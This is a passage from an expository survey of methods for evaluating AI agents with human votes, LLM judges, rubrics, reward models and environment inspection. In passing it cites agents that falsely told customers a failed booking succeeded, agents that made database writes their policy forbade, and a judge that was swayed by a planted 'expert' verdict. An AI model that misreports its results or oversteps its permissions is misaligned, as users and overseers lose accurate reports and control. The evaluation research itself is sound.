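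GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 are easier to compare because both succeeded on 88.1% of their attempts at the test tasks. GPT-5.5's successful runs averaged 0.80 and Opus 4.6's averaged 0.69. Even this gap is uncertain, since the intervals around the two models' overall scores overlap. GPT-5.5 ranks first, and the highest-ranked model whose interval is clearly below its own is Gemini 3.5 Flash, in 14th place. Gemini's successful runs averaged only 0.58, mainly because of extra tool calls. Since annotators split evenly on extra calls, someone should check what those calls were for before concluding the model is wasteful.

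The panel's verdict matters more than either weight, since a wrong verdict can change a run's score by as much as the full range from 0 to 1. To check the panel, Han and colleagues had a person grade 75 randomly chosen runs with the same rubric and final state but without the panel's verdicts. The person and the panel agreed on 90.7% of the runs (kappa 0.813), including all 30 by the twelve stronger models but only 38 of the 45 by the twelve weaker ones. In five of the seven disagreements the panel had failed a good run, and in the other two it had passed a bad one. The panel may also make mistakes on strong models, since 30 runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

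False passes by weak models can also distort the votes. A model that rarely succeeds has few passing runs, so false passes can make up a large share of them. Han and colleagues found that some of one weak model's passing runs were unreliable and removed them from the comparisons. After that, they checked samples of such runs before using them.

### Whether the weights carry over

Most of the votes come from one primary annotator. The bootstrap interval of 1.40 to 2.96 reflects how much the ratio might change with a different sample of votes from the same source, but not with different people, so another group's ratio could lie outside it. The annotators were interns and employees whose jobs include data annotation, rather than customers waiting for a car.

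The customers in the runs were simulated too. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 English-language service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users tended to be more cooperative and to give more information at once. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. RideWay's human helpers also talked to a simulated customer, so comparing agents with helpers is fair within the benchmark. But real customers may need more turns to explain what they want. If a company applied RideWay's reference effort to its live service, it would probably count some of those extra turns against the agent.

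A different kind of task could change the weights more drastically. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) measured how the quality of a result varied with the amount of text that people and an AI system exchanged to produce it. The correlation was +0.55 for writing a summary of related research and +0.27 for planning a trip, but −0.13 for analysing tables and −0.48 for making a chart. These correlations don't show that longer conversations caused the better summaries, but a penalty for every extra turn would still lower the scores of many of the best writing sessions. Han and colleagues limit this risk by comparing only successful runs. However, their score counts all successes as equally good, so it can't distinguish an excellent research summary from an acceptable one.

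RideWay covers one service in one language, and Han and colleagues warn that its weights may reflect local norms about how much an agent should confirm. They excluded models with hidden reasoning because the formula has no term for it. The formula also ignores waiting time and money. An evaluator in another field could reuse the method, but would need new votes to set the weights and new human reference runs for every task.

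## Building an automatic judge and fitting it to human labels

RideWay's effort score has only two weights, so 320 votes were enough to set them. A language-model judge can use far more information than the number of calls and turns, but it also has far more to adjust. In the formula ŷ = J(x, C), an evaluator can change the prompt and rubric in C, combine the verdicts ŷ of several judges, or retrain the model J. The number of labels needed rises roughly in that order.

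| Approach | What changes | Labels used for fitting, in the examples below |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | The instructions and the number of calls | None, though checking the result takes some |
| Graded examples | The examples in the prompt | 20 |
| Rubric rewriting | The text of the rubric | 111 |
| Learned aggregation | How several judges' scores combine | About 1,600 |
| Predicting divided opinion | The judge's weights | 50,000 |
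| Reward model | The model's weights | Millions, in Arena's case |

### Better prompts

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of reducing judges' biases, such as a preference for heavily formatted answers. Five judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) each read pairs of chat answers and chose A, B or a tie. Soumik ran them between April and June 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

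The simplest strategy was a minimal prompt. Others had the judge score the answers on a five-part rubric, had it reason step by step before its verdict, or ran it with the answers in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted. A combined strategy did all three. Soumik tested it on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human votes, and on about 200 from LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better but the other looks good on the surface.

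| Judge | MT-Bench: minimal → combined | LLMBar: minimal → combined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% |

Flash with the combined strategy cost about $0.001 per verdict and Claude about $0.015, so 10,000 verdicts would cost roughly $10 with Flash or $150 with Claude. The evidence suggests that a mid-priced model can do about as well as the leading ones for a fifteenth of the price. Soumik concludes that it can outperform them, but the gap of 1.5 points is six pairs out of 400, the confidence intervals overlap, and Flash's result was the best of many that Soumik measured on the same pairs. These prices are also for judging chat answers. An agent's trajectory can be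 many times longer, and the combined strategy means paying for the judge to read it twice.

Ties explain part of the difference between the two test sets. People declared a tie in 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs, while Flash declared 17 with the minimal prompt and 65 with the combined one. On LLMBar every tie is an error, so the same rule turns some correct verdicts into errors. Claude is an exception, since its ties fell from 98 to 50 while its agreement rose. Asking Claude to reason first was enough to reach 65.2% on MT-Bench and 87.0% on LLMBar. A prompt that helps on one kind of comparison can hurt on another, so an evaluator needs some human labels from the actual task even if the method uses none for fitting.

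### Graded examples

The next step up is to put human-graded examples into the prompt. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge developed with only 30 human-graded samples. A program used 20 of them to build examples for the prompt and kept 10 for testing. On those 10, a measure of closeness to the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The result is encouraging, but ten samples are too few to establish a gain of this size.

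Human labels for the same task may be especially useful. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns how agents handle private information, showed judges how several people had labelled another response to the same request. The judges' labels then moved closer to the researchers' carefully prepared ones, and the judges disagreed less with each other. This method suits a fixed benchmark, where old labels can help to grade each new agent, but it can't help with tasks that nobody has labelled yet.

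### Rewriting the rubric

Examples take up space in the prompt, and the judge has to work out for itself what they have in common. Another approach is to have a language model turn the labels into written criteria. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, call their version RubricForge. It starts from a competent generic rubric and repeats three steps:

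1. The judge grades a small batch of labelled trajectories with the current rubric.
2. A language model reads the cases that the judge got wrong, together with their true labels, and rewrites the rubric. Its instructions are to describe evidence visible in the trajectory.
3. The judge tries the new rubric on a separate validation set, and a program adds promising versions to a pool.

After about 200 judging calls, the program freezes the rubric with the best validation result. The judge can then grade any new trajectory in a single call, without access to the environment.

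Quinn and colleagues tested this on 173 trajectories from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, using 85 for rewriting, 26 for validation and 62 for the final test. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both agent and judge. Only 10 of the 62 test trajectories had succeeded.

| Judge | False passes among 52 failures | Successes recognized out of 10 | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
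| RubricForge | 6 (0.115) | 2 | 77.4% | 0.09 |
| Generic rubric | 9 (0.173) | 2 | 72.6% | 0.03 |
| Generic rubric with four graded examples | 17 (0.327) | 3 | 61.3% | −0.02 |
| Fail every run | 0 | 0 | 83.9% | 0.00 |

The false-pass rate fell by a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly halved. The whole difference comes from three trajectories that RubricForge failed and the generic rubric passed. In one of them, the booking tool had returned an error because the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The method is meant to catch such cases. But if the two rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all go the same way about one time in four. On WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47 failures.

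RubricForge is also a poor judge in absolute terms. Of the eight test runs it passed, six had failed. The four graded examples made the judging worse, unlike in the drug-discovery result, because they led the judge to pass far more runs. A 7B model may be too weak to apply any rubric to these conversations, so the experiment is a poor test of how much rewriting could help a current model.

The frozen rubric is at least easy to inspect. Its five criteria are authenticating the customer, verifying the order, fulfilling the request with the customer's confirmation, using tools without errors, and communicating clearly. Quinn and colleagues removed them one at a time. False passes rose from six to seven without the criterion on fulfilling the request and fell from six to five without the one on tool errors. Removing any of the other three made no difference. An evaluator could delete the criteria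 that had no effect, which isn't possible with a flaw learned in a model's weights.

The labels in this experiment came from outcome checks. At the 20 minutes per trajectory that Pisupati and colleagues measured for customer service, human labelling would take 37 hours for the 111 trajectories used for rewriting and validation, and another 21 hours for the test set. But people can label things that outcome checks don't measure, such as needless questions, and the rubric could then include criteria for them.

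Human labels also introduce a different kind of error. An annotator who reads only the conversation may believe the agent's closing message when it wrongly reports success. The rewriting model would then try to produce criteria that pass a failed run, so annotators should see the final state too. Annotators may also disagree with each other. If people would split evenly on a run, one person's label is close to a coin toss, yet the rewriting model will still try to find a criterion that explains it. Getting a second opinion on the cases that trigger a rewrite would cost much less than labelling everything twice.

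How well a judge agrees with human labels also depends on who did the labeling. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so random clicking doesn't explain the gap. A rubric that fits one group's labels may be useless for predicting the other's.

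*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports less success with rewriting the rubric. Its judge rated the code in 54 directories from 1 to 5, and with the original rubric it matched the reference score on 25 of them. Over four rounds of changes to the rubric, including stricter definitions and caps on the score for certain defects, it matched on 23 to 25. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score, with no change to the rubric, then raised the number of matches to 28. The differences are small, and only 15 of the 54 reference scores came from people, while the other 39 came from a model tuned to match people.

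In an earlier prototype from the same project, the rewriting program replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's replies became unreadable. The software silently recorded a 3 for each of them. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the placeholder as the best rubric. A judge that gives every run the same score is therefore a useful baseline. In the table above, failing every run gives the highest accuracy.

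### Combining several judges

With more labels, an evaluator can keep the judges as they are and fit the way their scores combine. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, used ten judges, each with a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness or conciseness. An aggregator f then learned to predict an overall preference score from the ten results:

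predicted preference = f(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀)

They tried two forms of f, a small neural network and a generalized additive model. The additive model fits a separate curve to each judge's score and adds up the results, so an evaluator can see what each judge contributes. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in preference scores that the prediction explains.

The best single judge reached an R² of 0.353, and the plain average of all ten reached 0.498. Rescaling that average with a fitted straight line raised it to 0.544. The additive model reached 0.575 and the neural network 0.578. More than half of the improvement over the plain average therefore came from correcting the scale, which takes only two fitted numbers, so someone with 50 labels could reasonably use the rescaled average.

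In this experiment, a language model simulated the human raters by playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. Each training label came from one character chosen at random. When Sprejer and colleagues averaged all 14 opinions instead, the additive model's R² rose to 0.695, so a good part of the unexplained variation came from disagreement between the characters. The learned aggregators were more robust than the plain average when some judges became too harsh or too generous. They were more vulnerable to distorted labels. When half of the simulated raters avoided the ends of the scale, R² fell below 0.40.

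*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, relies on human labels to study fourteen LLM judges that checked automatic feedback on faulty Python programs. Taking the majority verdict reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges considered invalid reduced it to 2.8%, and a regression fitted to five human-annotated datasets reduced it to 1.2%. The annotation took around 200 hours. The four-judge veto achieves most of the regression's improvement with a single threshold, but it would increase the error if the judges were already too strict.

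A majority vote helps little when judges make the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) treats each judge's scores as a direction in space and measures the angle between judges and people. Averaging more judges did not close the gap. Further training made the judges use more of the scale but barely reduced the angle. A learned aggregator has the same limit because it can only reweight the judges' scores, so it can't detect an unauthorized refund that every judge missed.

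In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose rotating the judges across test scenarios, an alternative that needs no labels. They found that judge biases are often as large as the model differences a benchmark is meant to detect, and that adding scenarios doesn't average the biases out. Rotation helps with biases that vary from judge to judge, but not with those that all the judges share.

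### Training a reward model

A reward model learns from preference votes by changing its own weights. Its scores r for the two outputs take the place of the strengths in the Bradley–Terry model, so the chance that people prefer the winner is σ(r_winner − r_loser). The penalty for each vote, or loss, is again the negative logarithm of that chance:

L = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

If the votes are independent, their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities, and the sum of the losses is the negative logarithm of that product. The weights that minimize the sum therefore make the observed votes most probable.

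Suppose the model scores the winning trajectory 2.0 and the losing one 1.0. The gap is 1.0, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73 and a loss of −log(0.73) ≈ 0.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − 0.73) = −0.27, so widening the gap reduces the loss. If a training step moved the scores directly, with a step size of 0.5, they would become about 2.13 and 0.87, widening the gap to 1.27 and reducing the loss to 0.25.

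If the person had voted for the other trajectory, the gap would be −1.0 and the loss 1.31. The slope would be −0.73, so the correction would be nearly three times as strong. Votes that the model rated unlikely therefore change it most, and mistaken votes can noticeably reduce its accuracy.

In practice, each training step changes the weights that produce both scores, so it also shifts the scores of trajectories that nobody has compared. This allows the model to generalize, but also to learn shortcuts. If the preferred trajectories in the training data tend to be longer, the model can reduce its loss by scoring longer trajectories higher.

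Only score differences between outputs for the same task are meaningful, so a score of 2 on a booking task cannot be compared with a 3 on a coding task. Evaluators can still compare two agents' average scores if both did the same tasks. The scores also have no threshold for success, because the better of two trajectories may still have failed. A vote provides very little information about a long run because it doesn't identify which of 50 steps determined the voter's preference. This is one reason reward models such as Arena's AutoEval need so many votes.

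Training a judge on verdicts about single runs avoids the problem of having no threshold for passing. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), the judge reads a task and a trajectory and answers with one word, for success or failure. Its score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words. The judge learns first from labelled verdicts and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers. It uses the same prompt for training and grading, which includes a warning that the agent's own claims of success are not evidence.

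### Predicting how people will divide

The majority label is B whether seven out of ten people prefer run B or all ten do. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer B. This is calibration in the statistical sense. Because such a judge takes both outputs together as input, it can also represent preference cycles, which a Bradley–Terry model rules out.

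When several people have labelled each pair, the judge can simply learn to reproduce the share who chose B. With only one label per pair, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the person chose B and 0 otherwise. Although no single label reveals the split, the reward favours an honest estimate of it. If 70% of people prefer B, a judge that always states 0.7 earns 1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.79 on average. Stating 1.0 would earn 0.70, and stating 0.5 would earn 0.75.

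Li and colleagues gave each method 50,000 labels, with ten labels on each of 5,000 pairs for one and a single label on each of 50,000 pairs for the other. The single labels worked better. With Gemma 2 9B as the judge, they gave 87.1% agreement with the majority, against 83.1% for the repeated labels, and reduced the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.097 to 0.076. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of pairs, which is plausible, but they also trained the two judges by different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

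Temperature scaling corrected the probabilities nearly as well with far fewer resources. It divides the model's raw scores by a single fitted number before converting them into probabilities, which makes an overconfident judge less confident. This reduced the error from 0.116 to 0.084. Agreement stayed at 80.7% because the correction never changes which output the judge prefers. It is the obvious method to try first for an evaluator who has few labels and mainly needs well-calibrated probabilities.

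The labels in this study came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing random characters. Li and colleagues also tested the trained judge on 1,000 pairs of answers, each judged by three human experts. It agreed with the majority on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This test measured only which answer the judge preferred, so it doesn't show whether the judge's probabilities match how real people split between the answers.

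In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) used real individual ratings. Their method leaves the judge's weights unchanged and learns a small correction to its activations at one layer, which varies by item. They measured the distance between the judge's predicted distribution of ratings and the human one, where 0 means the two are identical and about 0.83 means they don't overlap. Over 14 sets of ratings, the average distance fell from 0.565 to 0.352. The best method that adjusted only the judge's output reached 0.377, so here too a simple correction achieved most of the gain. The ratings covered summaries, chat and similar texts, but not agent trajectories.

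### Held-out tasks and ageing judges

Any of these methods can overfit a small label set. Wahi tuned the code judge on the 15 directories with human scores until it matched 80% of those scores. The same prompt matched only 51.9% of the reference scores across all 54 directories, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Some of that drop may be because a model produced the reference scores for those 39, but a drop this large is a strong reason not to report agreement from the tuning set.

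Choosing between candidate rubrics also fits the judge to the labels used to choose. If 20 rubrics are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, the best scorer on 25 validation trajectories would be expected to get about 86%, although it is no better than the rest. Real rubrics make overlapping errors, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. RubricForge gained 11.5 points over the generic rubric on its 26 validation trajectories and 4.8 on the test set. An evaluator therefore needs one set of labels for fitting, another for choosing, and a third held back for the final test.

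All attempts at the same task must go on the same side of the split. Ten attempts at the same refund request share a customer, a policy and a correct answer. If eight of them are in the fitting set, a judge can learn that this customer should not get a refund and grade the other two correctly without learning anything about refunds in general. Quinn and colleagues kept all attempts at a task together for this reason. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on mathematics and knowledge questions. Nearly all of their trained judges did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from training.

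They also tested what happens when the models under evaluation improve. They trained judges on answers from older, weaker models, then had them pick the correct answer from pairs written by stronger ones. On the mathematics questions, accuracy fell for every judge and training method. A strong model's mistakes may be harder for anyone to spot, so this drop alone does not prove that the judges were out of date. Better evidence is that retraining on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on the same test by up to 7.6 points. For two of the three judges, updating the existing judge with newer answers worked nearly as well as starting again.

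Singh and colleagues could label new answers automatically because their questions had known solutions. When people supply the labels, every update takes more of their time. Labels can also go out of date. If an airline starts to allow refunds that it used to refuse, a run that people correctly failed last month should now pass, but a judge trained on the old labels will keep failing similar runs until somebody labels new ones.

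## What a judge must see to grade an agent

New labels and a better rubric change how a judge weighs the evidence it receives, but they can't supply missing evidence. If an agent refunds the wrong amount and then tells the customer it refunded the right amount, a judge that reads only the final message will miss the error. Many grading errors come from missing evidence like this.

The fact a judge is missing may be in the state the run left behind, such as the contents of a file. You et al. point out that it may also lie outside the run, such as whether a dose in a medical report matches current prescribing information. Evaluators can choose among several inputs for the judge, and each exposes different failures.

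| Input | Failures it can expose | Failures it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Missing parts, contradictions, an admission of failure | Skipped checks, wrong actions behind a correct-looking reply |
| Messages and tool calls | Skipped steps, wrong tools, actions without permission | Calls that looked right but failed |
| Tool results | Errors that the agent ignored, claims that the data contradict | Anything that no tool returned |
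| Database state | Wrong, missing or forbidden changes | A bad route to the right state, false statements to the user |
| Code | Missing features, faulty logic | How the program looks and responds |
| Screenshots | Broken layout, wrong item or setting on screen | Motion, saved files, pages that nobody opened |
| Live use of the product | Dead buttons, frozen screens, controls that misbehave | Whatever the tester didn't try |

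An agent can fail even when the final database is correct. Im cites a study of airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the airline's policy even though the final state was correct.

### From the final answer to the full transcript

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures how much a judge gains from reading an agent's steps as well as its final reply. A scripted agent handles every request correctly at a simulated support desk. A program then changes one step of a run and replays it, so each faulty run has a correct version to compare it with. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without the eligibility check, leave the final reply unchanged.

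A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of those four kinds. This looks like partial detection, but the judge flagged the correct twins just as often. It was reading the same text in both cases. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting one rate from the other:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their correct twins flagged)

For these faults, Δ was zero. When the same model read the whole transcript with instructions to check each step, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs, for a Δ of 1. The instructions mattered too, since Δ was only 0.69 when the model read the whole transcript but was asked only about the reply.

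Missing evidence doesn't explain every error, though. One kind of fault added an invented promise to the reply, in plain view of both judges. The step-checking judge flagged one of the four promises every time and the other three only once in 42 runs, and the reply-only judge did about as badly. (The model was small, with 14 billion parameters, and the faults were artificial, so the exact rates say little about current judges.)

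A transcript also contains the agent's own account of what it did, which a judge may accept without checking. *EVIDENT* (2026) guards against this for agents that work on a screen. Its judge must first list what the screenshots show, without deciding whether the run succeeded. The agent's thoughts don't count as evidence unless the screen confirms them.

### The earlier finding on web agents

AgentRewardBench, published in 2025, compared automatic verdicts with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. According to Im's summary, the study tested 12 language-model judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks, and found that the rule-based checks under-reported success.

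*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found the same pattern on desktop tasks. Its annotators checked every run that OSWorld-Verified's scripts had passed and found no false passes. Among the runs that the scripts had failed, one annotator found 37 successes and the other 35, with 34 in common. The scripts missed these successes mainly because tasks had several valid solutions or ambiguous instructions. A check of the final state can fail a successful run, even with all the necessary evidence, if the answer it accepts is too narrow.

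People miss evidence too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful and judged 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

### Four verdicts on the same conversations

Web tasks rarely come with a written policy, so these studies couldn't separate a badly done task from a forbidden one. Im could, because tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, gives its customer-service agents a policy document. The study, from November 2026, used 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Two agents attempted each task three times under each of four safety settings, which makes 2,160 runs. Four evaluators scored all of them:

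- the benchmark's outcome check, which relies on an answer key for each task;
- a GPT-4.1-mini judge, which read the conversation and the tool calls and graded each run twice;
- the same judge with the policy document added;
- a simple rule, which compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether a change occurred.

The judge without the policy gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs, but agreed with the outcome check on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the check had failed, and failed only 17 that the check had passed.

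The judge's 98.2% agreement with itself is partly due to its high pass rate. It passed about 96% of all runs, and even two sets of random verdicts with a 95% pass rate would match on 90.5% of runs. Passing every run without reading it would have matched the outcome check 53.4% of the time, and the judge did less than three points better. The counts imply a kappa of about 0.07 between the judge and the outcome check.

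Grading a run twice exposes only the errors that vary between calls. If the judge hasn't seen the policy, or tends to take a polite ending as a sign of success, it repeats the same error on each call. More calls would make its verdicts more consistent but no more accurate.

To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any automatic verdict, then settled their disagreements together. They confirmed 11 forbidden writes, in which the agent changed the database when it should not have, and judged 55 runs fully correct. Im then had three judges grade the 120 runs from complete transcripts.

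| Evaluator | Agreement with people on whether the task was handled correctly | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
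| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

Agreement here is weighted to represent all 2,160 runs. Calling every run correct would have scored 56.8%, and the two older models barely improved on that. Giving them the policy document barely helped. With the document, Sol had the information it needed but still couldn't tell good runs from those with forbidden writes, because it became so strict that it caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 good runs.

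People also found the policy hard to apply. The two annotators agreed on whether a run complied with it in 74.2% of runs, with a kappa of 0.306, even after a meeting to clarify the criterion.

The rule caught all 11 forbidden writes by definition, because Im counted a run among them only if an unexpected write had occurred, which is what the rule checks. Better evidence for the rule is that it wrongly failed only 2 of the 55 good runs. It also had an advantage over the judges, because it took from the answer key whether each task called for a write. Im suggests a company could specify this for each type of request. That would work for some requests, but whether an airline should cancel a booking depends on the ticket, so the company would have to turn part of its policy into code.

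The rule also doesn't check the content of a write. The annotators found 53 runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data, and the rule caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a change was needed and the agent made one, but its content or timing was wrong. The outcome check caught 40 of the 53. A company could sensibly run the rule alongside a judge, though Im didn't test a combination.

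Missing evidence can also lead to false rejections. Under some of the safety settings, a model had to approve each write before it took effect, but the model saw only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail run, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result. The model rejected a legitimate change five times because nothing it saw confirmed the status, and the run ended without the change. In the retail tasks, 59.4% of tool results were longer than the limit. Anyone who builds a judge should therefore read the exact text that reaches it after trimming.

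These results come from one benchmark, judges from one company, and agents that were well over a year old. The annotators worked at the same company. Forbidden writes were more common in the airline tasks (19.3% of runs without safety settings) than in retail (0.8%), so their frequency won't carry over to other services. The judges' leniency probably carries over better, since it appeared in both domains.

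### What a reference answer adds

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how much a judge gains from seeing the correct answer. They generated 3,808 workflows, each with a request, 8 to 19 available tools and a correct sequence of two to five calls. Some calls need the results of others, so the order matters. Every request has an easy, a medium and a vaguer hard version, all with the same correct sequence.

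Five models planned the calls, and six judges graded the plans on the choice of tools, the arguments, the order and the coverage of the request. Each grade was 0, 0.5 or 1. A program computed the same four scores from the correct sequence, and the measure of a judge's accuracy was

alignment = 1 − |program's score − judge's score|

averaged over the four qualities. This is closeness to a program, not to people, although a person who reviewed 120 hard cases accepted 92.7% of the program's scores.

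In Verma and colleagues' summary, all six judges scored between 77% and 82% on hard requests without a reference answer, regardless of the judge's size. Single combinations of planner and judge ranged more widely, from 69.0% to 84.6%. The researchers call the 77–82% band a structural ceiling and attribute it mainly to the difficulty of the task.

The way alignment is scored suggests a simpler explanation. A judge that gives everything full marks gets an alignment equal to the program's average score. On hard requests, that average was about 75% across the five planners, while the best judge's alignment averaged 79.7%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the planner with the highest scores, giving full marks every time would have produced an alignment of 84.5%, and no judge exceeded 84.6%.

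The prompt without a reference had judges start from full marks, which must have encouraged this. When Verma and colleagues changed the starting score to 0.5, alignment rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two planners with the weakest models, but by no more than one point for the others. As with Im's judge, agreement was highest where the verdicts were least informative. The judges agreed with each other on 92.6% of grades without the reference and 79.1% with it.

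A reference answer helped some judges. QwQ-32B, the best of these when given a reference, averaged 83.4% on hard requests. But references lowered the overall alignment of GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9, mostly because these judges marked down workable plans whose steps were in a different order from the reference. As a control, Verma and colleagues gave judges a reference from an unrelated task. On hard requests, Gemini scored 78.9% with the right reference, 78.9% with the wrong one and 84.6% with none, so having any reference seems to have lowered its accuracy.

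Rubrics also had uneven effects. Asking for a separate grade on each quality, instead of a free-form assessment, raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and planner. For another, it raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. Having a judge reason at length before grading changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points.

### Judges that collect their own evidence

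An evaluator can't always know in advance which evidence a verdict will need. A judge with tools can go and look for it. You and colleagues write this as a loop:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t), o_t = Ω(a_t), s_(t+1) = u(s_t, a_t, o_t), ŷ = g(s_T)

Here s_t is everything the judge has so far, starting with the trajectory and the instructions. The judge uses its policy π, its way of choosing the next step, to pick a check a_t, such as opening a file. The check returns an observation o_t, which the judge adds to s_t. After T steps, the judge gives the verdict ŷ. With no checks, this reduces to the simple judge ŷ = J(x, C).

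In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without tools on 516 trajectories from web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the end state so that the judge could examine it. They measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of successful runs that it passed. Tools raised F1 by 0.13 on average, to about 0.72, which is a large gain but still leaves many wrong verdicts.

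Inspecting the application most clearly helps a judge avoid false passes. *VeriCUA* (2026) compared a judge that inspects the application with one that reads screenshots. With inspection, the false-pass rate fell from 27.9% to 13.9% on OSWorld and from 15.4% to 7.7% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The drop is partly because the inspecting judge gave no verdict on about a fifth of the cases, which the study counted as failures. Accuracy on OSWorld still rose from 73.4% to 79.5%, though the judge recognized slightly fewer of the successes.

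Inspecting the environment can also change the evidence. A different system with the same name, presented in *VeriCUA* (2026) as a way to train agents, uses a separate model to check the live environment for whatever the judge is unsure about. That model is instructed not to complete or repair the task. But each inspection starts from the state the last one left, so an accidental click could still change what the next one finds.

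A judge also does not always follow the evidence it finds. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that had to decide whether an agent had moved a set of customer records into a database. The judge counted the rows, checked the identifiers and the empty fields, and confirmed that every requirement was met. But its prompt included a claim that an expert had found the run a failure, and the judge deferred to the expert and failed the run, with a stated confidence of 0.7. An evaluator who gives a judge tools should keep other people's verdicts out of its prompt.

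### Using the product

The most direct evidence about software that people operate comes from operating it. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* on 6,858 pairs of websites from Arena's Code Arena, where users cast blind votes between two sites built to the same request. They dropped ties and sites that failed to build, and kept only votes from users who had spent between one and ten minutes trying the sites.

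The judges had to predict each vote. Some received only the code, others also received a screenshot of the landing page, and a third group also received a record of a computer-use agent taking up to 30 actions on each site. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of votes correctly from code, 67.6% with the screenshot and 69.1% with the record. A reward model that Chi and colleagues trained on 20,160 earlier votes predicted 68.2% correctly with code and 70.2% with the record. Another reward model, trained on the records alone, reached 69.0%, which is useful when an evaluator can't obtain a product's code.

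GPT-5.6 Luna did not improve significantly with either the screenshot or the record. Chi and colleagues suspect that the model relies on code and uses images poorly. Extra evidence, such as the policy document in Im's study, helps only a judge that can use it.

In further experiments on 3,327 pairs of games, adding a written list of the agent's actions and reasoning to the code left a reward model's accuracy at about 68.6%, while adding the video raised it to 70.2%. Sharper screenshots made almost no difference, but more frames helped. Without code, accuracy rose from 64.4% with the first frame alone to 67.8% with the first four and 69.3% with all 26. The first four frames span little more than half a second, so much of the benefit seems to come from seeing whether and how the game moves.

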